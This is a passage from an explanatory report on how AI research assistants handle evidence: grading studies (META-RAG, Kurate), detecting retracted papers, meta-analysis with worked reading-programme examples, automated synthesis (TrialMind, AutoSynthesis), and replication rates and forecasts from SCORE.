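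Sun and colleagues tested META-RAG on 5,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The largest model they tried, Qwen2.5-32B, answered 62.1% correctly with no articles. Ordinary retrieval, in which the model ranked the articles itself, lowered its score to 60.2%, while META-RAG's quality filter raised it to 64.3%. But the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen did worse with META-RAG's articles (30.8%) than with none (35.1%).

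The headline improvement of 11.4 percentage points comes from a smaller test with Llama 3 8B, which scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with a random selection of the retrieved articles. It scored 38.7% with no articles, so the gain over not searching was 5.3 points. Removing the applicability analysis lowered the META-RAG score to 34.7%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other two analyses. That fits Cartwright's objection, since a sound study of the wrong patients can still lead to the wrong answer.

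Discarding dissenting articles is fairly safe for an exam question, which has one right answer, but on an open research question the dissent may be the most important thing to report. The second analysis also ignores study size. Most articles did not report standard errors, so Sun and colleagues gave every article the same variance, which makes this step a form of vote counting. The reliability cutoff can protect a strong dissenting study, but only if the language model has rated its methods correctly.

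### Kurate and the agreement of models with experts

In *Kurate*, Vowels and Cummins (2026) describe a system released in October 2026 that examines each paper in much more detail. It collects the paper along with its trial registration, its protocol (the plan the researchers wrote beforehand) and any retraction notice. Language models then extract the facts that require interpretation. They must link each fact to the passage that supports it or mark it as unavailable, so a reader can check the basis for a score.

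Vowels and Cummins ran Kurate on 4,347 papers, 3,913 of which report randomized trials. It scores eight dimensions:

- statistical power, meaning whether the study was large enough for its main claim
- causal identification, meaning whether the design supports a conclusion about cause
- preregistration
- selective reporting
- measurement validity
- whether the researchers planned the analysis in advance
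- transparency of reporting
- conflicts of interest and funding

The first two carry three times the weight of the last two. Kurate combines the scores into a grade from A to F and separately checks for "dealbreakers", such as compromised randomization, that can rule a paper out whatever its grade. It excluded 53% of the papers, including 72 of the 280 that had earned an A. The separate check is sensible because a paper with a fatal flaw can still have a high average score.

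SPRINT, a well-known trial of blood pressure targets with 9,361 participants, scored 0.92 out of 1, an A. It received full marks for statistical power because the paper gives a power calculation and the researchers enrolled more people than planned. It lost the most points on causal identification because the paper does not fully explain how the researchers concealed group assignments or whether they blinded anyone.

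Missing information can lower a score even when the research was sound. Only 4.3% of papers from before 2000 earned a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onwards. Vowels and Cummins think the wider availability of registrations and protocols may explain part of the rise. An assistant that ranked papers by these grades would add to some models' existing bias toward recent pages.

Vowels and Cummins validated Kurate by comparing the facts it extracted with experts' labels on 60 documents that they had not used in development. Kurate matched 91% of the labels in trial protocols and 79% in published results. It did worst on some of the details that a grader most needs, such as the confidence interval, which it got right in 19 of 30 cases in the published results, and the justification for the sample size, which it got right in 17 of 30. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement,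 Kurate scored 0.94 on protocols and 0.81 on results, compared with 0.89 for an individual expert. But the expert's score covers all 119 questions in the benchmark, while Kurate's scores cover only 9 questions for protocols and 15 for results, and those questions were probably easier.

This validation covers only Kurate's reading of papers, not its judgement of them. Vowels and Cummins have not compared its scores, grades or exclusions with those of experts, or checked whether it gives the same paper the same grade twice. A linked passage shows that the words are in the paper, but the system can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

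According to Vowels and Cummins, no expert-labelled benchmark for such judgements exists yet, and experts would not fully agree on the labels. The benchmark's two human annotators agreed at 0.78 on the same chance-corrected measure, even when they only had to find facts in the trial documents. Guyatt and colleagues note that studies have also found low agreement between reviewers who use RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging risk of bias in trials. When experts disagree, a model can match one and contradict another, so an assistant should give reasons for its rating.

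### Detecting retracted papers

Checking for a retraction takes much less judgement, because public databases list retracted papers. AI tools have still done badly at it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. They included the ten most cited retracted papers on record, and several had appeared in *The Lancet*, *Nature*, *Science* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a ranking based on reputation would put them near the top.

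The researchers asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. In overviews and article lists, Copilot presented a retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so for eight. These error counts may make the tools look more reliable than they are, because a tool that failed to find the paper made no error.

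The sample was small, and 13 of the 15 papers were medical. The answers date from June to September 2025, so current or paid versions may do better. Labenbacher and colleagues marked vague phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong, which was strict but reasonable, since a reader could take that phrase to mean an ordinary scientific dispute.

The earlier test in which ChatGPT never flagged any of 217 retracted or problematic papers was harder in one respect, because the model was given nothing that revealed the problem. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* explains that the researchers provided only titles and abstracts and did not ask about retraction, because ordinary users would not. Some search tools already do better. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, reports that several of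 the eight he tried on a well-known retracted paper, including Ai2 Scholar QA and one mode of Elicit, flagged the retraction.

A warning should also give the reason for the retraction, because retractions differ in what they imply about a finding. Two of the 15 papers in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues were retracted for very different reasons. *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which had suggested a link between a vaccine and autism, after an inquiry found serious misconduct. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a trial of the Mediterranean diet because of errors in randomization, and published a reanalysis that reached a similar conclusion.

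Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers check citations against sources such as Crossref and PubMed's retraction notices before the user sees the answer. The check should also cover files that users upload, since a PDF saved before a retraction won't include the notice.

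## Combining studies into one estimate

An assistant that has dropped the retracted papers and graded the rest may still have several sound studies that give different answers. A meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Most meta-analyses take a weighted average of the results, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers.

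Suppose four trials have compared the same reading programme with ordinary lessons. Each trial's result is the difference between the two groups' average test scores, divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual pupils' scores. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move the estimate from the true value, and it is smaller in larger trials.

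| Pupils (approximate) | Effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 1.09 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.12 |

An assistant that found only the 64-pupil trial could report a large and statistically significant benefit, and cite a randomized trial for it.

### Why counting studies fails

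The usual vote count sorts studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, and takes the largest group as the answer. Only the 64-pupil trial has an interval that excludes zero, so the count is three to one against the reading programme. If the assistant counts only the direction of each result, all four studies favour it.

Counting significant results is misleading because it treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence against that effect. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, give the example of two studies that find exactly the same effect. If only one is large enough to reach significance, the count records one success and one failure.

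Counting how many studies reach significance can become more misleading as studies accumulate. A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* examined the trials in 256 Cochrane mental health reviews and found a median power of 32% to detect an effect of 0.40. Suppose a treatment has that effect and every trial of it has that power. A single trial has a 32% chance of reaching significance, but the chance that most trials do so is 19% with five trials, 10% with 11 and 4% with 21, so someone who kept counting would become more certain that a useful treatment did nothing.

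Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin analysed the problem in *Vote counting methods in research synthesis* (1980) and again in a 1985 book. According to Viechtbauer's (2016) summary, they found that when power is low, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows towards infinity. Extra studies help the count when power is above about one half but hurt it when power is lower.

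Averaging the same five trials would detect the effect about 92% of the time if the effect were the same size in all of them. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* shows that under this assumption a meta-analysis always has more power than any single study in it.

McKenzie and Brennan call vote counting by significance "unacceptable", but they allow counting the directions of effects when studies report nothing more. *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis* (Bushman and Wang, 2009) also reserves the better versions of vote counting for studies that give too little information to calculate an effect size. McKenzie and Brennan add that phrases such as "most studies found", which an assistant can easily write after reading six abstracts, are informal vote counts, often made without a stated rule.

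### Weighting by precision

The standard remedy is to weight each study by the inverse of its variance, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

pooled effect = sum of (effect × 1/SE²) / sum of (1/SE²)

The four trials get weights of 16, 25, 100 and 400, which add up to 541. The estimate is

(16 × 0.60 + 25 × 0.35 + 100 × 0.10 + 400 × 0.02) / 541 = 36.35 / 541 = 0.07

The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.043. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.02 to 0.15. A plain average of the four effects is 0.27.

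For trials like these, the weights are almost proportional to the number of pupils, so the method is much like weighting the soy taste tests by their number of tasters. The 1,600-pupil trial gets 74% of the weight and the 64-pupil trial gets 3%. A reader who had seen only the small trial would expect an effect about nine times the pooled one. The programme could still help, since the interval includes a benefit of 0.15, which might be worth having if the programme is cheap.

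This is a fixed-effect meta-analysis. Its interval is calculated as if the programme had the same true effect in every trial and the results differed only by chance.

### When the studies disagree by more than chance

Reviewers check that assumption with a statistic called Q. For each study, they take the difference between its effect and the pooled effect, square it, and multiply by the study's weight. Q is the sum:

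Q = 4.54 + 2.00 + 0.11 + 0.89 = 7.5

If only chance separated the trials, Q would average 3, one less than the number of studies. The excess indicates heterogeneity, meaning that the results vary by more than chance would explain. I² expresses it as a share of the total:

I² = (7.5 − 3) / 7.5 = 60%

So an estimated 60% of the variation reflects something other than chance. Deeks and colleagues describe an I² of 30% to 60% as possibly moderate heterogeneity and 50% to 90% as possibly substantial. They made the ranges overlap because they consider fixed thresholds misleading and because I² is very uncertain when there are few studies.

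Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published the best-known way of allowing for heterogeneity in 1986. Their random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial, perhaps because schools or teachers differ, and it estimates the average of those true effects. It first estimates their variance, called τ² (tau squared). With w for each study's weight, the formula is

τ² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) / (sum of w − sum of w² / sum of w)

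For the four trials this is 4.54 / 225, or 0.020. The model then adds τ² to every study's own variance before it calculates the weight, as slides from Cochrane (2022) set out:

new weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

The new weights are 12.1, 16.6, 33.2 and 44.1. The estimate rises from 0.07 to 0.16, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.35.

The estimate moves towards the small trials' results because adding the same amount to every variance increases the smallest variances by the largest proportion. It multiplies the variance of the 1,600-pupil trial by nine but raises that of the 64-pupil trial by only a third. The largest trial's share of the weight falls from 74% to 42%, and the smallest trial's share rises from 3% to 11%. This shift is justified because, if the effect really varies between schools, even a perfect measurement in one group of schools reveals little about the others.

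The random-effects interval is probably still too narrow, because it treats τ² as known when four studies are barely enough to estimate it. Cochrane's software prompts reviewers to use the wider Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval when there are more than two studies and some heterogeneity. For these trials, that interval runs from −0.19 to 0.52, which includes both modest harm and a medium benefit. It more fairly reflects what four conflicting trials can establish about the average school.

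A user may care more about the effect in the next school than in the average one. A prediction interval estimates the range of true effects in trials like these, and here it would run from about −0.4 to 0.7. Deeks and colleagues recommend prediction intervals only for around five or more studies, so an assistant should not quote that range as a finding.

Deeks and colleagues do not recommend one model for every review, but they rule out using a significance test for heterogeneity to choose between models. They also remind reviewers that they may decline to average the results, particularly when some studies found benefit and others found harm. If reading improved in one school and got worse in another, the average may not describe any school.

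### Missing studies

Every calculation so far assumed that the four trials were the only ones. Publication bias makes that doubtful, and it affects small studies most. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues explain in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* that a small trial can easily go unpublished and unnoticed, which is unlikely to happen to a large one. If several other 64-pupil trials found nothing and were never written up, the one with an effect of 0.60 was probably published because it happened to get a large result by chance.

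Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, measured the effect of keeping only significant results. They re-examined a review of whether people, such as pilots, perform better when they know what is going on around them. The review had averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations and got 0.46. Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers and got 0.29. They could restore the missing results because the reviewer had excluded them openly, which isn't possible when results were never published.

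The random-effects model makes this bias worse, since it gives extra weight to small studies, which are the most likely to be a biased selection. Sterne and colleagues describe an extreme case. A meta-analysis of small trials had found that intravenous magnesium reduced deaths after a heart attack. A very large trial, ISIS-4, then found no benefit. When researchers added ISIS-4 to the earlier trials, a fixed-effect analysis gave it 90% of the weight and showed no benefit. In a random-effects analysis of the same data, the small trials dominated and magnesium still appeared to reduce deaths. A further trial, MAGIC, also found no effect on deaths, with an odds ratio of 1.0 (0.8 to 1.1).

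Reviewers look for this pattern with a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, with large studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely by chance, so an unbiased set forms an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one bottom corner will be empty. The four reading trials form a diagonal line instead, because the larger trials found smaller effects.

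A lopsided plot does not prove publication bias. Small trials may have weaker methods that inflate their results. Their effects may also be genuinely larger, for instance because early trials recruit high-risk patients who have the most to gain, or because a small team delivers the treatment more carefully. Chance can also make a plot lopsided, especially when there are few studies. Researchers who examined the magnesium trials doubted that publication bias was the whole explanation, because many of the small trials had published non-significant results. They thought flawed methods or improvements in ordinary heart care were more plausible explanations.

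One statistical correction, called trim and fill, removes small studies from the crowded side of the plot until it looks symmetrical, finds the centre, and then puts the studies back along with invented mirror images of them. Another draws a line through the effects and extends it to a standard error of zero, as in a trial of unlimited size.

For the reading trials, that line ends at −0.11. This "corrected" estimate implies that the programme does harm, although none of the four trials found any. The method treats the whole slant as bias and extends it beyond the data. Dozens of studies would make the line steadier, but the method still couldn't separate bias from a real difference between small and large trials. Such corrections are useful for testing how far a conclusion depends on the small studies. They can't recover missing results, and a symmetrical plot doesn't guarantee that nothing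 is missing.

Searching for the missing trials is better than using a formula. Many researchers now register trials before starting them, so reviewers can look for registered trials whose results were never reported. In *ROB-ME*, Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) offer a tool for judging the risk that missing results have biased a particular meta-analysis. They say earlier methods did not assess this. An assistant can at least check whether the reviewers searched a trial registry.

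### Criticisms of meta-analysis

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in 2011 that meta-analysis does not deserve its place at the top of the evidence hierarchy. Analysts must decide which studies to include, which outcome to use, how to judge quality and how to average the results. Reasonable people make these choices differently, so the method does not constrain them enough to settle a dispute, and someone who wants a particular answer can make choices that favour it. He preferred judgements that draw on many kinds of evidence, including knowledge of how a treatment works.

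The reading trials partly support Stegenga. The same four results gave 0.07 or 0.16 depending on the model, and −0.11 after a correction. But all the intervals for the two averages include zero, and neither average is close to 0.60, so the choices changed the answer much less than reading a single small trial would. Reviewers can also fix their choices in a protocol and report how the answer changes under other choices, as Deeks and colleagues advise. A specialist who weighs the literature informally makes the same choices without writing them down, so although Stegenga's argument is a good reason to distrust a lone pooled number, it is a poor reason to return to unaided judgement.

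In *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis criticized the large number of overlapping reviews, many by researchers with a financial interest in the result. Between 2007 and 2014, researchers published 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression, most with some link to industry. Ioannidis guessed that only about 3% of all meta-analyses were both well done and clinically useful.

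That 3% is a rough personal estimate, and a redundant review can still be correct. But ten meta-analyses of the same 20 trials all rest on the same evidence, so a search assistant that cites five of them in agreement has gone back to vote counting. It would do better to choose one, preferring a recent review with a full search, a published protocol and authors who do not sell the treatment.

Large trials are the hardest test of meta-analyses of earlier studies. In 1997 Jacques LeLorier and colleagues compared 12 large trials with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions. The trials failed to confirm about a third of the benefits that the meta-analyses had found, and they found a benefit in about a third of the cases where the meta-analyses had found none.

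Those figures make the record look worse than it was, because they depend on which side of the significance threshold each result fell. The estimates differed significantly in only five of 40 comparisons. A large trial can also be unrepresentative if its patients or standard of care were unusual. Still, an assistant should treat a pooled estimate built entirely from small trials as provisional. *Statistical power in clinical trials of interventions* also found somewhat smaller effects in adequately powered trials than in underpowered ones. GRADE reviewers can lower their rating for the same reasons, but the pooled number alone doesn't show these problems.

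### How far automation has come

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called TrialMind on 100 published reviews of cancer treatments, which together included 2,220 studies. Its searches found 78% of the studies in the average review. GPT-4 found 7% when asked simply to write a search query. A search built by hand from the key terms of the question found 19%, though a specialist librarian would presumably do better.

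TrialMind did well mainly because it retrieved far more records. On immunotherapy, its searches returned 22,084, compared with 27 for GPT-4's. That many records then have to be sorted. When Wang and colleagues gave TrialMind 2,000 candidate papers per review, it ranked more than 80% of the papers that belonged in the review among its top 100. GPT-4 is an old model, but a current assistant that reads a few dozen pages would also see only a small fraction of what a search as broad as TrialMind's returns.

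AutoSynthesis goes all the way to a pooled estimate. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, divide the work among language-model agents:

1. One agent turns the user's question into a plan, including rules for which studies to include.
2. Others search five sources, such as PubMed and Semantic Scholar, download the papers and decide which are eligible.
3. An extraction agent maps each paper's experiments and outcomes, then records the relevant numbers.
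4. A validation agent looks for each number in the paper, corrects errors and deletes any number it cannot find.
5. Ordinary program code, not a language model, calculates the effect sizes and the random-effects average.
6. The system then checks for publication bias and risk of bias, and writes a report.

In July 2026, Taherinezhad and colleagues asked it whether messages written by language models persuade people more than those written by humans. A run with the small model GPT-5.4-mini took about half an hour and cost around $1.50. A manual systematic review often takes more than a thousand hours of work.

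A 2025 meta-analysis by experts, two of whom also worked on AutoSynthesis, pooled seven studies and found an effect of 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09), no detectable difference. AutoSynthesis pooled eight studies and found 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23), a small but statistically significant advantage for the language models.

Taherinezhad and colleagues call these estimates similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a margin other researchers have used for reanalyses. That margin is too wide here, because it would count anything from −0.18 to 0.22 as agreement with the experts, even though −0.18 would mean that humans were more persuasive and 0.22 would mean that AI was. Each estimate also lies outside the other's confidence interval. A user who asked whether AI-written messages are more persuasive would hear "no clear difference" from the experts and "yes, slightly" from the machine.

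Some of the gap is not due to error. AutoSynthesis found five of the experts' seven studies. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it could not get the full text of the other. It also added three studies that the experts did not include. One appeared after the experts' search, and another was a preprint on a site they had not searched. The third was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

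Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the search, but the system and the experts also extracted different numbers from the same papers. For the seven effect sizes in both analyses, the system's values and the experts' values had a correlation of only 0.69. An automated check that a number appears in a paper won't catch one that was copied correctly but belongs to the wrong outcome.

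The average also hid differences between topics that would interest a user more. In AutoSynthesis's breakdown, the effect was 0.33 for general persuasion, 0.18 for politics and −0.02 for health. Each of these figures rests on only five to eight estimates, and Deeks and colleagues warn that such subgroups often mislead when studies are few, so the differences still need to be confirmed. But if the effect does depend on the topic, a different mix of studies alone would change the average.

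A single comparison on one question can't establish how often AutoSynthesis would agree with experts. It does show that an assistant can now produce a professional-looking meta-analysis for the price of a coffee, and that its conclusion can differ from the experts' with no visible sign of a problem.

### What an assistant can do within one query

Taherinezhad and colleagues think their system is most promising for updating good existing reviews, and the same approach suits a search assistant. Searching exhaustively, setting rules for including studies, judging bias and asking researchers for unpublished data all take time and expertise, so an assistant should rely on a published review for this work when a good one exists.

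Within a single reply, the assistant can then check the date of the review's search, look for newer trials and retractions, and calculate whether they change the result. Suppose a review reports the fixed-effect estimate for the reading programme, 0.07 with an interval of −0.02 to 0.15. The assistant can work out the standard error from the width of the interval, and from that the total weight of 541. If a new trial's estimate is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.04, its weight is 625, and the updated estimate is 36.35 / 1,166, or 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). The assistant should run this calculation as code, as AutoSynthesis does. For a random-effects update it needs the result of every study, because a new trial also changes τ².

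Checking for newer trials matters most when the review pooled only small ones. An assistant that relied only on the magnesium meta-analysis would have recommended a treatment that ISIS-4 had already found ineffective.

When no review exists, an assistant can pool the studies it finds if their treatments and outcomes are similar enough. It should give both the fixed-effect and the random-effects estimates and state how many studies it used. It should also say that its search was brief, because studies it missed could change the answer more than the choice of formula.

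## How far to trust a single unreplicated finding

When a search finds only one study, an assistant has no other results to average with it. The assistant can assess the study's methods, but a careful study can still reach a wrong answer by chance. It can also consider how often similar findings have held up when other researchers tested them again.

### The SCORE replications

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme to find faster ways of judging research. As part of it, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields such as psychology, economics and education. For every claim, the original researchers had reported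 an effect.

The replicators collected new data or found existing data that the original researchers had not used. They used the original materials where they could, and outside reviewers checked their plans in advance. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect of the original size, so the great majority should have succeeded if the original estimates were accurate.

Tyner and colleagues counted a replication as successful if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims (55.1%) replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts equally, the rate is 49.3% (confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). For 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

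The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The size of a correlation ranges from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), and squaring it gives the share of variation that two things have in common. That share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Some shrinkage would have occurred even if every researcher had behaved perfectly. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance, so a sample of significant results contains too many overestimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and publication bias makes it worse.

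Tyner and colleagues chose the eligible papers at random, but teams then replicated the ones they had the time, money and expertise to repeat, so the 164 papers are not a random sample. Nobody knows whether this raised or lowered the success rate.

### Why thirteen definitions disagree

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other definitions of success. Across all 13, the share of papers that replicated ran from 28.6% to 74.8%.

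For example, suppose an original study had 206 participants and a correlation of 0.25 (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.37), and its replication had 545 participants and a correlation of 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18). These sample sizes and correlations are SCORE's medians. The pair meets four of the seven definitions below and fails the other three.

| Definition | What counts as success | This pair | SCORE papers that succeeded |
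|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined show a significant effect | Passes | 75% |
| Small telescopes | The replication's effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Passes | 69% |
| Prediction interval | The replication's effect is within the range expected from chance error in both studies | Passes, barely | 51% |
| Significance | The replication alone shows a significant effect with the same pattern | Passes | 49% |
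| Original's interval | The replication's effect is inside the original's confidence interval | Fails | 39% |
| Bayes factor | The replication's data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | Fails | 35% |
| Replication's interval | The original's effect is inside the replication's confidence interval | Fails | 29% |

The meta-analysis definition is the most lenient because it includes the original result, which was already significant. The two confidence-interval definitions are strict because they test whether the original study got the size of the effect right, so they count a replication as a failure even if its effect is much larger than the original one. Some of the spread is also due to the fact that most of the definitions could not be applied to every paper.

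A user who wants to know whether a treatment has any effect needs the significance definition of replication. If the user wants to know how much it helps, the assistant should report the size of the replication's effect, because saying only that the finding "replicated" could leave the user expecting an effect two and a half times too large.

### Replication rates in other fields

Within SCORE, replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the sample had only 13 education papers, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The New York Times (2026) describes two earlier projects with similar results. One matched the original findings of 39 of 100 psychology papers, and the other confirmed fewer than half of the results it retested from 50 cancer biology experiments. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications,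 reports a rate of 46% for 41 claims about health behaviour.

Most early findings in genetics did not replicate consistently. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Geneticists can test thousands of variants, most of which have nothing to do with a given disease, so chance alone produces many statistically significant results.

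### The chance that a significant finding is true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, expressed this reasoning as a formula. It uses the prior (the share of tested hypotheses that are true), the power of the studies, and the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a study finds an effect where none exists. In terms of probabilities, the formula is

chance true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

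Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 250 of which are true. With 50% power, they detect 125 of the true effects. At the usual 5% threshold, they also get significant results for 37.5 of the 750 false hypotheses, on average. The chance that a significant finding is true is 125 / 162.5, or 77%. With 20% power, they detect only 50 true effects but get just as many false positives, and the chance falls to 57%.

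These figures assume complete and honest reporting. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive, perhaps after trying several methods and choosing the best result. If that share is 10%, the 77% in the example falls to 56%.

The chance that a finding is real also falls when many teams study the same question and only one result gets attention. Suppose ten teams, each with 20% power, test a hypothesis, and there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones. If an assistant knows only that at least one team found a significant effect, the chance that the effect is real is 18%, according to Ioannidis's formula for several teams. Moonesinghe and colleagues extended the formula to cases where more than one team finds an effect. If at least three of the ten do, the chance is 74%. An assistant that retrieves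 one positive study should therefore look hard for other studies of the same question.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they called Ioannidis's proof that most published findings are false partly circular, because his assumptions prevented any study from supplying strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the chance of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples, depending on the type of research. The formula is ordinary probability theory, and the dispute is over the numbers to put into it. Lowering the prior from 25% to 10% in the example reduces the answer from 77% to 53%, and nobody can measure a field's prior precisely. An assistant can use the formula to reason about a finding, but it should not present the result as a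 measured probability.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses another limitation of the model, which treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Real effects vary in size. For example, a drug that shortens a cold by ten minutes has a true effect that no patient would notice.

### What one replication changes

The same formula gives the chance that a finding is true after a replication attempt, with 77% as the new prior. Of 1,000 such findings, 769 would be true and 231 false. Suppose other researchers try to replicate all of them with 90% power. They succeed for 692 of the true findings and 12 of the false ones, so a finding that replicates has a 98% chance of being true. They fail for 77 true findings and 219 false ones, so a finding that doesn't replicate has a 26% chance of being true.

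That 26% is probably too low in practice. Replicators often calculate power by assuming the effect is as large as the original estimate, which the winner's curse has usually inflated. If the original correlation was 0.25, a sample of 164 people gives 90% power to detect it. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same sample has only about 25% power, and a failed replication lowers the chance that the finding is true from 77% to 73%. SCORE's larger samples only reduce this problem, since 545 people still give about 65% power to detect a correlation of 0.10.

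Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, found the same lopsided pattern with a model that allows effects of any size. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, meaning a result at least that extreme would occur 5% of the time if there were no effect, they estimated a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers this chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%.

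A successful replication can still mislead if both studies share a flaw. For example, more case-control studies of coffee and pancreatic cancer would probably have found the same false link, which smoking created.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

An assistant can't run a replication while a user waits, but it could try to predict the outcome. The p-value alone is informative. Vu and Faridani estimated the chance that a replication with the original sample size would succeed in three sets of experiments:

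| Field | Original p-value 0.05 | Original p-value 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% |

A finding needed a p-value of 0.0001 or lower, depending on the field, to have an 80% chance of replicating. Most of the findings may still be true even if their chances of replicating are low. In one worked example, 77% of significant findings were true, but with 50% power only about 40% would replicate at the same sample size.

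Vu and Faridani tested their method on 70 real replications, using the sample sizes the replicators had chosen. They measured its error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The method scored 0.216, and prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the outcomes, scored 0.220. The scores are almost the same, but the method needed only the published statistics. Both are much closer to 0.25 than to zero.

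SCORE tested human forecasts of replication in two projects. In one, participants traded contracts whose value depended on whether a finding replicated, and the price served as the forecast. In the other, groups discussed each paper before giving their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets classified 73% correctly and the discussion groups 68%, a gap that means little with so few replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that did not, each method gave the replicated finding the higher score about 76% of the time.

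Prediction markets and surveys did less well at predicting whether 28 classic findings about social psychology and decision-making would replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes (interval 0.07 to 0.69). For surveys, the correlation was 0.26, with an interval that included zero. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

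Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three AI systems for SCORE, and none could separate the findings that replicated from those that did not. In a related experiment, reported in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 past replications and had them bet on 30 new ones. The programs failed in one way such systems can, by predicting success for all 30, when only 17 succeeded. When human researchers joined the trading, the average error fell in four of six fields, but the mixed markets still predicted only 16 of the 30 correctly.

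Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used language models to simulate the participants in 14 experiments. If the simulated answers showed the original effect, the researchers predicted that it would replicate with people. Mistral 7B, a small model, did best among the main results they report, with an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were right with the share of actual successes that were predicted. Because nine of the 14 findings had replicated, a program that always predicted success would have scored 78%. Unlike such a program, Mistral identified some of the failures, but it produced usable answers for only 11 experiments. The models' training data may also have included discussions of these well-known studies.

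The most recent results come from a public contest that the Center for Open Science ran in three rounds in 2025 and 2026. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 on 132 claims. All 15 teams beat it in the second round, after the organisers released the first round's outcomes for training. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median accuracy of 63% for that round, up from 51%. In the third round, on the 41 health behaviour claims, only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25.

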